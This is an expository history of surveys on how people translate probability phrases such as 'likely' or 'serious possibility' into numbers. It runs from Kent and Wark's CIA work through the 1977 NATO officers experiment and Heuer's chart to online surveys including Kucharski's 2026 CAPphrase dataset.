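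| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 10–30 |
| Some slight chance | 10 | 10 | 77% | 0–20 |

Wark described each range as the most common answer plus and minus 10, but some of his ranges don't fit that description. "Probably" would run from 65 to 85 on the analysts' answer, but his range of 60 to 80 matches the policy officers' answer. His range for "highly likely" centres on 85, halfway between the two groups' answers. He seems to have adjusted for the policy officers without mentioning it.

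Twelve of the sixteen terms express a better than even chance, three a lower one, and none covers 30 to 40 percent. Kent had run into the same shortage when he looked for words to describe a danger with a 30 percent chance.

### Wark's results against Kent's table

Readers agreed with Kent on his central phrases. He treated "likely" and "probable" as synonyms covering 63 to 87 percent, and respondents put both between 60 and 80. They agreed with one another most closely on "almost certainly", and their figure for it fell within Kent's band.

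Respondents' answers matched Kent's other synonyms less closely. He counted "highly likely" as another way of writing "almost certain", but the policy officers' most common answer for it was 80 percent, which is only "probable" on his chart. He treated "unlikely" as equivalent to "probably not", which he centred on 30 percent, but respondents put both at 20. The three-to-one odds in his note to readers were closer to what people understood than his chart was.

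Kent's list also gave "we believe" and "we estimate" as synonyms for "probable". Wark found that "believe" alone failed, with only 55 percent of analysts placing it within 10 points of 70. "Estimate" also failed, and it went into category D because so many respondents refused to give it a number. But a verb such as "believe" is odd to rate without a sentence. When the analysts, who wrote such phrases, read "We believe ... will not be ...", 76 percent agreed on roughly 80, enough to pass. Only 63 percent of the policy officers, who had to act on them, agreed.

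Kent reserved "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" for cases without odds, but the analysts' most common answer for each was 50. Agreement was 73 percent for "may", 66 for "might", 60 for "could" and 53 for "possibly", so only "may" passed. The range of 40 to 60 for "may" is the least trustworthy of the sixteen because of how Wark recorded answers. He noted that somebody who shared Kent's view and marked everything from 10 to 90 for "possible" would be recorded as a 50. A 50 could therefore mean "an even chance" or "any chance". A writer who took the list at face value would use "may" for an even chance, which is not what Kent's estimators meant by it.

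"Serious possibility" did as badly as the story of the Yugoslav estimate suggests. The analysts' answers had two peaks, and only 49 percent of analysts were within 10 points of the higher one, at 60. The answers that Wark treated as significant ran from 25 to 95 percent on the graph, a slightly wider spread than among the Board members in 1951. One test sentence used "may well", another expression on Kent's forbidden list. The answers again had two peaks, and 43 percent of analysts agreed.

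The survey also bears on Kent's quarrel with the "poets", the colleagues who thought such words should not have fixed meanings. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for all 41 expressions. The others all gave odds for at least half of the expressions, and 80 percent of them did so for two-thirds. Wark conceded that some people who disapproved of the idea had probably thrown the form away, and he did not report how many he had sent out. Still, he showed that plenty of officials could think of these words as odds without much trouble.

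### Policy officers and weak points

Wark concluded that policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than analysts, but his tables show this for only five of the expressions that both groups rated on their own. The policy officers' most common answer was 5 or 10 points lower for "undoubtedly", "highly probable", "highly likely", "probably" and "estimate". The two groups' most common answers were the same for most of the others, including all three phrases for low chances. For "serious possibility", the policy officers' answer was higher, at 70 against the analysts' 60. So policy officers tended to take an analyst's confident phrases to mean a slightly lower chance than the analyst intended, and "serious possibility" to mean a higher one.

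Group averages also hid differences between offices. Some analysts' offices and some policy staffs did not share the general consensus. Wark thought the differences were usually small for the sixteen that passed.

Wark acknowledged that he had run the survey informally, so a supervisor's attitude, collusion within an office or a misunderstanding of its purpose could have biased the answers, although he found no obvious sign of this when he read the forms. He thought the sentences were the worst part. Several were long and tangled, and respondents may have drawn on what they knew of the subject. In one, the writers noted that the North Koreans had shown marked respect for American power and did not expect this attitude to change. Wark then asked how likely the North Koreans were to continue provocations against South Korea. He admitted in a footnote that this question does not follow from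 the sentence. The answers ran from 5 to 95 percent, with three peaks. It was a bad question, but a policymaker reading the original sentence might well have asked it.

Wark wrote that if he ran the survey again, he would rewrite the sentences and standardise the conditions. He still concluded that where he could compare the same wording in a sentence and alone, the most common answers were within 10 points of each other.

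The expressions of size and time mostly failed. One of them, "next few years", matters for forecasts. Respondents were willing to define it, but 19 percent took it to mean two to three years, 30 percent two to four and 34 percent two to five. Two readers who agree exactly on what "likely" means in "an attack is likely in the next few years" can still disagree about when to expect the attack.

### Why "unlikely" is further from even than "likely"

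Psychologists and statisticians soon began to publish similar surveys. They probably had not seen Wark's, which the CIA kept classified until the 1990s. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, obtained numbers from 188 people for 41 phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but phrases that look like mirror images did not have averages symmetric around 0.5. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79, while "quite unlikely" averaged 0.11 instead of the 0.21 that symmetry would give.

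A writer can therefore change a reader's estimate by rewording a sentence without changing its logical meaning. On these averages, "The coup will quite likely fail" implies a 21 percent chance of success, while "The coup is quite unlikely to succeed" implies 11 percent.

Wark's respondents had similarly put "likely" at 70 and "unlikely" at 20, which add up to 90 instead of 100. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same pattern in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), where positive phrases were closer to 50 percent than their negatives, except for those built on the word "chance". Kent's chart shows the opposite pattern, with "probable" at 75 and "probably not" at 30, so its lower half needs more correction than its upper half.

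Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, reduced the effect to a rule. Adding "very" or a negative halves the distance between the original phrase and the end of the scale, though a negative moves the phrase to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70, which is 30 points short of 100, "very likely" should be 15 points short, at 85. "Unlikely" should be 15 points above 0, at 15, and "very unlikely" half of that, at about 7.

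The rule fits the averages well. By this rule, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, 15 short of 100, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" add up to about 92. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which uses Mosteller and Youtz's averages as a human benchmark for language models, puts the human shortfalls at 15 and 7 points. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found an average of 84 percent for "very likely".

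### Stable averages and scattered readers

Mosteller and Youtz collected average figures for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Most averages varied only modestly between groups. Other studies they reviewed found that meanings were stable over 20 years and changed little in translation. They thought the figures were consistent enough to form the basis of an agreed code, much as Wark had.

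Mosteller and Youtz drew part of their evidence from their own survey, whose data they published as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006). Of 637 members of the National Association of Science Writers, 238 (37 percent) replied. Respondents gave their own figure for each expression and the highest and lowest figures they thought their readers would accept. Half of them saw the expressions in each group running from high to low and the other half from low to high, which made little difference.

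A stable average helps a drafter choose among phrases, but it is less useful to an individual reader of the report. In a 1989 experiment by Reagan and colleagues on 115 psychology students, the average for "likely" was close to other groups' averages, yet individual answers ran from 50 to 95 percent. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, reviewed many such studies and found that agreement was greatest near certainty, near impossibility and around an even chance. Agreement was weakest in the ranges between, which include "probable", "unlikely" and many of the hard judgments in an estimate.

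Even the averages vary in some comparisons. Kong, Barnett, Mosteller and colleagues (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found that physicians, medical students and other medical professionals gave almost identical median figures for 12 expressions. When the researchers compared seven of the 12 with an earlier study, the expressions fell in the same order but had different numbers. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 samples from 1967 to 2018, including Lichtenstein and Newman's. For 29 of 35 phrases, the averages differed between samples by far more than chance would explain. The samples mixed medical, financial and neutral settings, so context probably explains some of the variation.

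Wark's finding that context hardly mattered has not held up well either. Budescu and Wallsten describe a 1982 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom that nearly repeated his test. Political forecasters gave numbers for 14 terms, first in isolation and then in paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. They disagreed more about most of the terms when they read them in the paragraphs. Wark had mainly compared the most common answers, which can stay the same even when the other answers become more spread out.

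In another experiment that Budescu and Wallsten recount, the respondents were American weather forecasters, who may use "chance" in a rain forecast only for probabilities of 30 to 50 percent. In medical examples, they took "chance" to mean 39 percent on average for a twisted ankle being sprained and not broken, and 18 percent for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. The two reviewers concluded that nobody can legislate meanings. That seems too strong for this evidence, because the official definition covered rain and nobody had asked the forecasters to apply it to medical questions. The experiment does show that a definition learned for one subject doesn't automatically carry over to others.

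Writers who choose their own phrases vary at least as much as readers do. In one experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 pictured probabilities. In his literature review *Verbal uncertainty expressions*, Druzdzel found that people who use such phrases severely underestimate how differently others interpret them. He also found that most people agree on the meaning of some phrases, and thought that a small, carefully chosen vocabulary would allow precise communication. Kent had tried to create such a vocabulary with his five grades.

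### "Possible"

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception among their 52 expressions because it had "distinctly different meanings for different people". According to Petridis and colleagues, some respondents answered near zero and others near fifty. The average is about 37, a number that few respondents can have had in mind.

The phrases are vague even to a single reader. In a 1986 experiment, Budescu, Wallsten and their colleagues had each person name the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could describe. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Someone who thinks "possible" covers everything from 5 to 60 percent, but can give only one number, has to pick a number in that range more or less arbitrarily. That may be part of the reason for the two peaks.

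All of this supports Kent's decision to attach no odds to "possible", but not his hope that readers would take the word alone to mean that nobody could give any. An estimator who cannot give odds would do better to say so explicitly, which the convention of Kent's office did not allow.

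## The sixteen phrases shown to NATO officers, reported in 1977

In their 1977 *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, Scott Barclay and colleagues at Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in McLean, Virginia, reported a test of sixteen probability phrases on 23 NATO officers. It was much smaller than Wark's survey, which the CIA was still keeping secret. The test is now probably the best-known evidence on how people understand such phrases, and many people wrongly credit it to Kent.

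The firm worked under contract for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Kelly, Peterson and colleagues (1974) explain in *Decision Theory Research*, a progress report on that contract, that the handbook was for managers who had to organise a decision analysis, not for the technicians who carried it out. The firm finished a first printing in November 1973, and instructors at the Defense Intelligence School soon used it. A decision analysis lays out the options, the uncertain events that could follow each one, and numbers for the value and probability of every outcome. Phrases such as "probably" were an obstacle because the method multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, which must be a number.

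### One sentence, sixteen versions

NATO intelligence analysts ran the experiment because they worried about being misunderstood. Barclay and his colleagues did not name the analysts or say when they ran it. It probably took place between 1964 and 1977, because Barclay and his colleagues dated Kent's scale to 1964 and believed that the officers knew it.

The analysts wrote versions of one sentence that differed only in the probability phrase. One version was "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and another began "We believe that". The 23 officers ranged from squadron leader, the air force equivalent of a major, to lieutenant general, and all were used to reading intelligence publications. They gave the percentage they would attach to each version if they read it in an intelligence article.

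The table shows the sixteen phrases in the handbook's order, with the grade that Kent's article gives each one.

| Phrase shown to the officers | Kent's grade |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly | Almost certain |
| Highly likely | Almost certain |
| Very good chance | Not in Kent's article |
| Probable | Probable |
| Likely | Probable |
| Probably | Probable |
| We believe | Probable |
| Better than even | 50–50 (as "chances a little better than even") |
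| We doubt | Probably not |
| Improbable | Probably not |
| Unlikely | Probably not |
| Probably not | Probably not |
| Little chance | Not in Kent's article |
| Almost no chance | Not in Kent's article |
| Highly unlikely | Not in Kent's article |
| Chances are slight | Not in Kent's article |

Eleven of the sixteen phrases are Kent's, if "better than even" counts as his. Four of the other five describe low chances. None of the phrases comes from Kent's lowest grade, "almost certainly not", although "chances are slight" is close to his "some slight chance". The experiment so could not test how readers understood his wording for the least likely events.

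Eight of the phrases describe the invasion as more likely than not and the other eight as less likely than not, so none means an even chance. Palouse Wargaming Journal's *Measuring Perceptions of Uncertainty* (2017) includes "about even" in its table, but that table draws on a later survey. The phrases are only roughly in order from high to low, since "almost no chance" is listed above "highly unlikely" and "chances are slight".

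### The dots and the shaded bands

The handbook charts the results, with a row for each phrase and a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Each dot is one officer's answer, and shaded areas mark the ranges that Kent proposed. The chart shows how closely the officers agreed with one another and with Kent.

The officers mostly agreed about "better than even", probably because "even" sets a floor of 50 percent and a reader can assume that a writer who meant 90 would have chosen a stronger phrase. Barclay and his colleagues generally saw "tremendous variation" in how the officers read the other phrases. Wark's analysts had also agreed fairly well on "better than even chance", but agreed more closely on "almost certainly".

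Barclay and his colleagues concluded that the officers were clearly not using Kent's scale even though they were familiar with it. They did not explain how the officers knew it, though copies of Kent's chart had been circulating since the 1950s. Nothing in the handbook's account suggests that anyone asked the officers to apply the scale or gave them a copy to consult. The result is therefore evidence that having seen a scale is not enough to make people use it, but it does not show how people interpret the phrases when the scale is in front of them.

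Barclay and his colleagues added that the answers would still have varied if the officers had followed Kent exactly, because some of his bands are wide. One officer could take "probable" to mean 65 percent and another 85 percent, and both would be within his range.

### What 23 answers can show

If 23 experienced officers give very different figures for the same sentence, a writer cannot count on every reader taking the phrase the same way, and a larger survey would not change that. This is the handbook's main conclusion, and it is sound.

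The chart is much weaker evidence of what a phrase means on average. Suppose the answers for "likely" have a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of 15 points. The average of 23 answers then has a standard error of 15 divided by the square root of 23, or about 3 points, so the average for all such officers could easily be 6 points higher or lower. The chart can therefore separate "likely" from "unlikely", but it can't show whether officers think "likely" is stronger than "probable".

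Rare misreadings are also easy to miss in a group of 23 officers. If one officer in ten would take "unlikely" to mean more than 50 percent, the group has about a 91 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in fifty would, the chance falls to about 37 percent. A larger survey tends to turn up more extreme answers even when its respondents are no more divided, so comparing the widest spread of the NATO dots with that of a survey of thousands is misleading.

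The choice of Czechoslovakia causes a different problem. Even if the officers answered before the Soviet-led invasion of August 1968, they surely had opinions about Soviet intentions. An officer who thought an invasion very likely might have given a high figure to "we doubt" because he distrusted the forecast, not because of what he thought "doubt" meant. The officers were supposed to report how they would read the statement, but it is hard to separate that from their own view of the Soviets. A second sentence on a neutral subject would have helped. So would a chart linking each officer's sixteen answers, to show whether the same few people gave the extreme figures every time.

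The handbook also omits how the analysts chose the officers and whether English was their first language. Each officer rated all sixteen versions and could compare them, whereas someone reading a real report sees only one phrase.

### A cease-fire and the case for numbers

Barclay and his colleagues also described a smaller test of two people who wrote intelligence reports. An analyst agreed to replace the probability phrases in one of his articles with numbers. The first statement was that a cease-fire was holding "but it could be broken within a week". He said he had meant a 30 percent chance that it would be broken. A colleague who had helped him prepare the statement put the chance at 80 percent, though both had believed until then that they agreed.

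Kent had found the same problem on his Board in 1951, though this case involved only two people and one word. "Could" was vague enough for both analysts to sign. Kent's rule would not have prevented this. He allowed "could" only where the writer had no odds to offer, but both analysts had odds as soon as somebody asked. The two analysts were also reporting their own beliefs about the cease-fire, whereas the officers in the NATO experiment were reporting how they understood other people's words.

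Barclay and his colleagues concluded that people who want to be precise about uncertainty should use percentages or odds. They knew that many people dislike giving numbers, often because a number seems too precise, and they described ways around this. One was the probability wheel, a disk in two colours with a spinning pointer. The person adjusts the orange part until the pointer seems as likely to stop on orange as, for example, the Spanish monarchy is to fall within the next year. The percentage is printed on the back.

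Another method was to offer a choice of bets. The person imagines a prize, such as a trip to Greece, and chooses whether to win it if a Republican wins the next presidential election or if somebody draws a red ball from an urn in which 60 of the 100 balls are red. Choosing the urn implies that the person gives the Republican less than a 60 percent chance. The questioner changes the mix of balls until the person has no preference between the bets. The share of red balls is then the person's probability for a Republican win.

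These methods answer part of the complaint made by Kent's "poets", since someone who refuses to write "60 percent" may still be able to choose between two bets. But they don't guarantee a good answer. Kelly and colleagues reported on a project in which the firm helped defence analysts prepare twelve weekly forecasts of whether North Vietnam would launch a countrywide offensive in the South within ninety days. The analysts judged how strongly each piece of evidence pointed towards an offensive and expressed this as a ratio. When they could not see the overall odds that their ratios produced, they tended to give ratios that didn't match what they thought.

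Some intelligence officials were already trying out numbers. According to Marchio, the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages beside judgments in some of its reports in January 1976, along with the letters A, B or C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency surveyed 750 readers and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters, which the agency dropped that July. It kept the percentages until at least August 1977 and probably for about two years more, although some analysts feared that readers would see more precision than the evidence justified.

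In April 1977, the same year the handbook made its case for numbers, a CIA study based on 97 interviews found little demand for them. The people interviewed, who wrote or used intelligence, seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted that the words do not mean the same to everyone.

### Heuer's reprint

The chart reached a much wider audience through Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who reviewed psychology research for the agency's analysts. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for internal use between 1978 and 1986. Chapter 12, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, reprints the chart as Figure 18, "Measuring Perceptions of Uncertainty".

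Heuer credited the experiment correctly, citing Barclay's handbook in a footnote. He described an experiment with 23 NATO officers and explained the dots and the shading. In another footnote he warned that the ranges shaded as Kent's differ slightly from those in Kent's article, but did not say why. He left out the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the officers' ranks, the NATO analysts who ran the experiment, and the remark that the officers knew Kent's scale.

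Heuer also used the chart to argue that probability phrases are "empty shells" that readers fill with what they already believe, so that a vague report may have no effect on anyone. His example is a report that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the American embassy in Cairo. An ambassador who already thinks the risk is at most one in a hundred may do very little, while one who thinks it could be one in four may do a great deal, and both can believe that the report supports them. This is plausible, but the chart doesn't demonstrate it, because the handbook doesn't give the officers' own expectations about Czechoslovakia. A test of Heuer's idea would have to record what readers believed first and then check whether their figures followed.

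Heuer had also seen vague wording make people who mostly agreed think they disagreed. For months he argued with a colleague about an important source. Heuer said the man was probably genuine, and the colleague said he was probably under hostile control. When Heuer finally asked for a number, the colleague said the chance of hostile control was at least 51 percent, and Heuer said the same of the chance that the source was genuine. They decided that they had mostly agreed all along that the matter was very uncertain. Both figures were minimums, so a real disagreement was still possible, but the answers ended the argument.

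He suggested putting the probability in brackets after the phrase, either as odds ("less than a one-in-four chance") or as a range ("5 to 20 percent"). He preferred odds because he thought most people understand them better. He also recommended an exercise for training courses, in which students underline every expression of uncertainty in a short report and write above it the probability they think the author intended. He wrote that their answers usually differ so much that they remember the lesson.

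Heuer pointed out that a numerical probability also needs a time limit. In his example, an event with a 5 percent chance of happening in the coming month has a 60 percent chance of happening within a year (12 × 5). This is correct if the event can happen only once and the analyst now assigns 5 percent to each of the twelve months. If instead the event has a 5 percent chance of happening in any month when it hasn't happened yet, the chance for the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

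### How the list became Kent's

A hurried reader of Heuer's book could easily mistake the experiment for Kent's. Heuer introduces Kent two paragraphs before the chart and names him again in the sentence explaining the shading, but names Barclay only in the footnotes.

Some later accounts described the experiment accurately. The Guardian's *How probable is 'probable'?* (2015) presented the chart simply as the result of an experiment with 23 NATO officers. In May 2017 the Palouse Wargaming Journal, a blog, also took its account of the experiment from Heuer, but added that the phrases were based on Kent's 1964 work. This is partly true, since eleven of them are in his article.

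By July 2018 Kent was being mistaken for the experimenter. According to a Harvard repository's summary of *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018), Kent himself showed the sentences to about two dozen NATO officers and asked them to turn the words into numbers. *Levels of Uncertainty*, a blog post from late 2020 or later, makes the same mistake and adds a date. It describes a survey of 23 officers "carried out by Sherman Kent in the 1960's", though it correctly names the 1977 handbook as the place of publication.

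The handbook contradicts this. It credits the experiment to NATO intelligence analysts and mentions Kent only as the man whose scale the officers ignored.

Kent chose his bands by judgment before the survey, and the dots show how far the officers' readings strayed from them. The false version, which credits Kent with questioning the officers himself in the 1960s, makes his scale look like a summary of their answers and the dots look like the raw data behind his bands. It also leaves out the remark that the officers already knew the scale, which anyone planning to issue a new one would want to know.

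## The internet surveys of 2015 to 2026

Heuer's chart also prompted people outside intelligence to repeat the experiment. Between 2015 and 2026, at least five surveys asked the public about the 1977 phrases or similar lists. The largest had more than 5,000 respondents, compared with the handbook's 23, but they were not selected for experience reading intelligence reports.

### Reddit and Illinois

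In 2015 a Reddit user called zonination asked readers of r/samplesize, a forum for surveys, what probability they would assign to each of the sixteen phrases plus "about even". The answers and charts are in a public repository, *Perceptions of Probability and Numbers* (zonination, 2016). Zonination labelled it a reproduction of the "Sherman-Kent Study", with Heuer's chart beside it. This mistaken credit to Kent was online by August 2017, about a year before the Mauboussins' article repeated it.

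Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, redrew the chart in *Perceptions of probability* (2017) and counted 46 respondents. Nine of the 17 phrases had extreme outliers, including answers of 100 percent for "probably not" and "little chance". Wicklin thought that the people who gave these answers had misunderstood the task or were being silly on purpose. Answers for "likely", "probable" and "we believe" had the same median but very different spreads.

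In 2019 a researcher at the University of Illinois put the same 17 phrases to contacts on social media, and 123 people replied, most of them undergraduates. The researcher ranked the phrases by interquartile range, the range that holds the middle half of the answers. It was zero for "about even", since at least half the respondents wrote exactly 50, 5 points for "better than even" (55 to 60), and 10 for "likely" (65 to 75). The widest ranges, at 20 points, were for "unlikely" and "we doubt" (both 10 to 30) and "we believe" (65 to 85). Kent's office constantly used the verbs "doubt" and "believe".

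### Kent's synonyms in the wrong rows

The Illinois researcher also compared the results with Kent's scale, but put some of Kent's synonyms in the wrong rows. "Could", "may", "might", "perhaps" and "conceivable" are listed under "probable", with a range of 63 to 87 percent, although Kent attached no odds to them. "Unlikely" and "improbable" are listed under "chances about even" instead of "probably not", an error that probably comes from the misprint in the CIA's 1994 edition.

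This table implies that Kent let an estimator write "an attack is unlikely" about a 50 percent chance and "an attack may come" about a 75 percent chance. It also makes "unlikely" appear to have fallen 30 points since 1964, because its median in the survey column is 20. But Wark's analysts had also most often answered 20. The researcher correctly concluded that perceptions had changed very little, but the misplaced words suggest a large change.

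### New words in *Harvard Business Review* and at YouGov

Andrew Mauboussin, a data scientist at Twitter, and his father Michael, research director at an investment firm, wrote a largely new list for their 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review*. It included words for how often something happens, such as "usually", "always" and "never". These suit repeated events, but an estimator would not normally write that a particular coup will "usually" succeed. Quartz's *Here's a handy tool to help you talk about probability* describes an online tool, built on their data, that gives the closest word to a number the user enters.

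About 1,700 people had answered by the time of the article. Collins (2018), in *How likely is “likely”?*, reports the ranges after excluding the lowest and highest 5 percent of answers. "Likely" ranged from 55 to 90 percent, and even "always" ranged from 90 to 100. "Real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80, as "serious possibility" had on Kent's Board, so the "real possibility" of the March 1951 draft would have been no clearer. The Mauboussins also found that women tended to assign the phrases higher probabilities than men did.

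FlowingData's *How people interpret probability through words* (2018) covered the survey, and the site's author wanted to see the opposite test, in which people see a probability and supply the word. The polling company YouGov ran a similar test in 2020, asking Britons to pick the best description for each of a set of probabilities. It also asked them to score 16 words from 0 to 10. *How likely is likely?* (Smith, 2020) reports that the two methods gave different results. While 29 percent scored "very likely" as 9 out of 10, 45 percent chose it to describe a 90 percent chance, and another 34 percent chose "almost certain". Half described a 50 percent chance as "likely", and 17 percent called it "unlikely".

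"Likely" scored 6.65 on average, so a writer who uses it for an even chance will probably mislead readers who share the writer's vocabulary. All the other surveys measured only how people read the phrases, so they could not detect this.

In August 2020 the American site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning the presidential election, the same as in 2016, when he won and many people decided that the model had been wrong. With that forecast in mind, YouGov asked people what they would think if a tennis player won after a sports analytics firm had given that player a low chance. When the player's chance was about 29 percent, 34 percent of respondents would conclude that the model was wrong and 29 percent that it was right. When the chance was 1 percent, 49 percent would conclude that it was wrong. Typically 37 percent said they didn't know. Putting a number in a report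 removes doubt about what the writer meant, but many readers will still take one unexpected result as proof that the estimate was bad.

### Kucharski's quiz

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski wanted more data than these surveys offered. The largest open dataset he could find covered just over a hundred people, and most surveys had asked people only to assign numbers to phrases, not to say which of two phrases was stronger. He built an online quiz and released the answers in February 2026 as CAPphrase, short for Comparative and Absolute Probability phrase dataset. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that it holds more than 150,000 judgments.

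Respondents first chose the phrase that conveyed the higher probability in each of ten pairs. The last pair repeated the first in reverse order to test whether people answered consistently. Respondents then gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, which the quiz shuffled for each person. Questions about age, education, country and fluency in English were optional.

The next table follows the 1977 list through all five surveys.

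| Survey | People | Phrases from the 1977 list | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| zonination, 2015 | 46 | All sixteen | Added "about even" |
| Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018 | About 1,700 | Among them "likely" and "probably" | Largely new list, with "real possibility", "possibly", "usually", "always" and "never" |
| University of Illinois, 2019 | 123 | All sixteen | Added "about even"; "almost certainly" became "almost certain" |
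| YouGov (Smith), 2020 | Britons | Among them "likely" and "almost certain" | Separate list of 16, with "very likely", "very unlikely", "50/50" and "maybe" |
| CAPphrase (Kucharski), 2026 | 5,174 | Twelve | Dropped "probably", "probably not", "we believe" and "we doubt"; added "about even", "will happen", "may happen", "might happen", "could happen", "remote chance" and "realistic possibility"; "almost certainly" became "almost certain" |

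Kucharski dropped "we believe" and "we doubt", the last phrases that used the estimators' own verbs. "Remote chance" and "realistic possibility" come from current British official usage.

Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the averages and spreads for all 19 phrases, which appear below beside the Illinois medians. The last column gives the range without the lowest and highest tenths of answers.

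| Phrase | Illinois median | CAPphrase median | CAPphrase mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will happen | – | 100 | 97.6 | 6.9 | 91–100 |
| Almost certain | 95 | 95 | 94.0 | 5.8 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 90 | 85.3 | 10.9 | 75–95 |
| Very good chance | 80 | 80 | 79.2 | 9.9 | 70–90 |
| Likely | 70 | 75 | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 70 | 75 | 71.4 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
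| Better than even | 60 | 60 | 58.1 | 6.8 | 51–65 |
| Realistic possibility | – | 60 | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| About even | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| May happen | – | 40 | 41.9 | 17.0 | 20–60 |
| Might happen | – | 40 | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| Could happen | – | 40 | 39.7 | 18.2 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Improbable | 10 | 10 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 1–30 |
| Chances are slight | 10 | 10 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 5–25 |
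| Little chance | 10 | 10 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 5–20 |
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 5 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 1–20 |
| Remote chance | – | 5 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 1–20 |
| Almost no chance | 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1–10 |

Thirteen phrases appear in both surveys, and eleven of them have the same median. The other two, "likely" and "probable", differ by 5 points.

Respondents disagreed most about "realistic possibility". The standard deviation of their answers was twice that for "likely", and a quarter of them put the phrase below 40 percent, although the median was 60. British official guidance defines it as 40 to 50 percent. Like "serious possibility" and "real possibility" before it, the phrase has drawn answers from roughly 20 to 80 percent.

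In Kucharski's survey, "may", "might" and "could" each have a median of 40 and a wide spread. That median may be as uninformative as the 50 that Wark recorded for them, because Kucharski's respondents also had to give a single number.

Measuring spread in percentage points also understates the disagreement about rare events. "Remote chance" and "very good chance" have the same standard deviation, 9.9 points, but a tenth of respondents took "remote chance" to mean 1 percent or less and a tenth took it to mean 20 percent or more. For the commander with $100 million worth of aircraft at risk, the expected loss is at most $1 million under the first reading and at least $20 million under the second, which is enough to justify moving the aircraft.

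A few of the oddest answers are mistakes. The standard deviation for "highly unlikely" is larger than for "unlikely", probably because some people misread it as "highly likely". In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski removed any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean. Thimons's figures include those answers. Applied to them, the rule would exclude anything above about 59 percent for "highly unlikely" (9.2 + 4 × 12.4), but nothing for "realistic possibility", where the limit would be 139 percent. The rule therefore removes misreadings of clear phrases but keeps answers that reflect real disagreement.

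### People who contradicted themselves

The paired comparisons show which differences between phrases people can detect. Nobody chose "almost no chance" over "will happen", but respondents split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". People sometimes reversed their choice when they saw such a pair again.

*How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) is the most detailed analysis of these choices. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote it without human steering and included the code. "Likely" beat "probable" in 53 percent of their 473 direct comparisons. The analysis also compared each person's choices with the numbers that person gave later. The choices agreed with the numbers 99 percent of the time when the numbers were more than 40 points apart, and 73 percent of the time when they were less than 5 points apart.

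The 73 percent comes only from people who gave two phrases different figures less than 5 points apart, so each had used at least one figure that wasn't a multiple of 5, such as 72 or 88. Even these people could not reliably keep their phrases in order. Still, a ranking of the 19 phrases built from the choices alone was almost identical to the ranking by median. Respondents share a rough order for the phrases but not a fine one, and a writer who uses "probable" for 65 percent and "likely" for 75 will not get the difference across.

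Most answers were round numbers. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. About 80 percent of the Reddit answers and 86 percent of the Illinois answers were multiples of 5. Rounding explains part of the match between the medians, because a 2-point shift in what people think can easily leave a rounded median unchanged. People round much less near zero. On Reddit, 44 of the 46 answers for "likely" were multiples of 5, compared with 18 for "almost no chance", for which many people wrote 1, 2 or 3.

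### Who answered, and what they saw

Kucharski found small differences between groups. For the same phrase, Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and people aged 55 to 64 gave numbers 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44. For "likely", each difference is about 2 percentage points. People with more degrees gave slightly lower numbers, according to the BBC radio programme *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), on which Kucharski appeared. Phrases that came late in the shuffled list got slightly higher numbers. Kucharski doubted that such differences matter in practice, and he was probably right, since most people round their answers to steps larger than these differences. He didn't ask respondents their sex, so his data can't confirm the Mauboussins' finding about women.

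Hardin (2026), in *How Likely is ‘Likely’?*, found that people who were not fluent in English gave less extreme numbers, a little higher for phrases that express low probabilities and a little lower for those that express high ones. This difference would matter in an alliance such as NATO, but only 40 of the 5,174 respondents said they were not fluent.

The more serious weakness is that respondents chose themselves. FlowingData's *Your interpretation of uncertainty language compared* (2026) sent readers of a site about charts to the quiz in January, and such readers may have thought more than most people about percentages. Of the respondents who named their country, 78 percent lived in Britain or the United States. Only 160 people said they were under 25.

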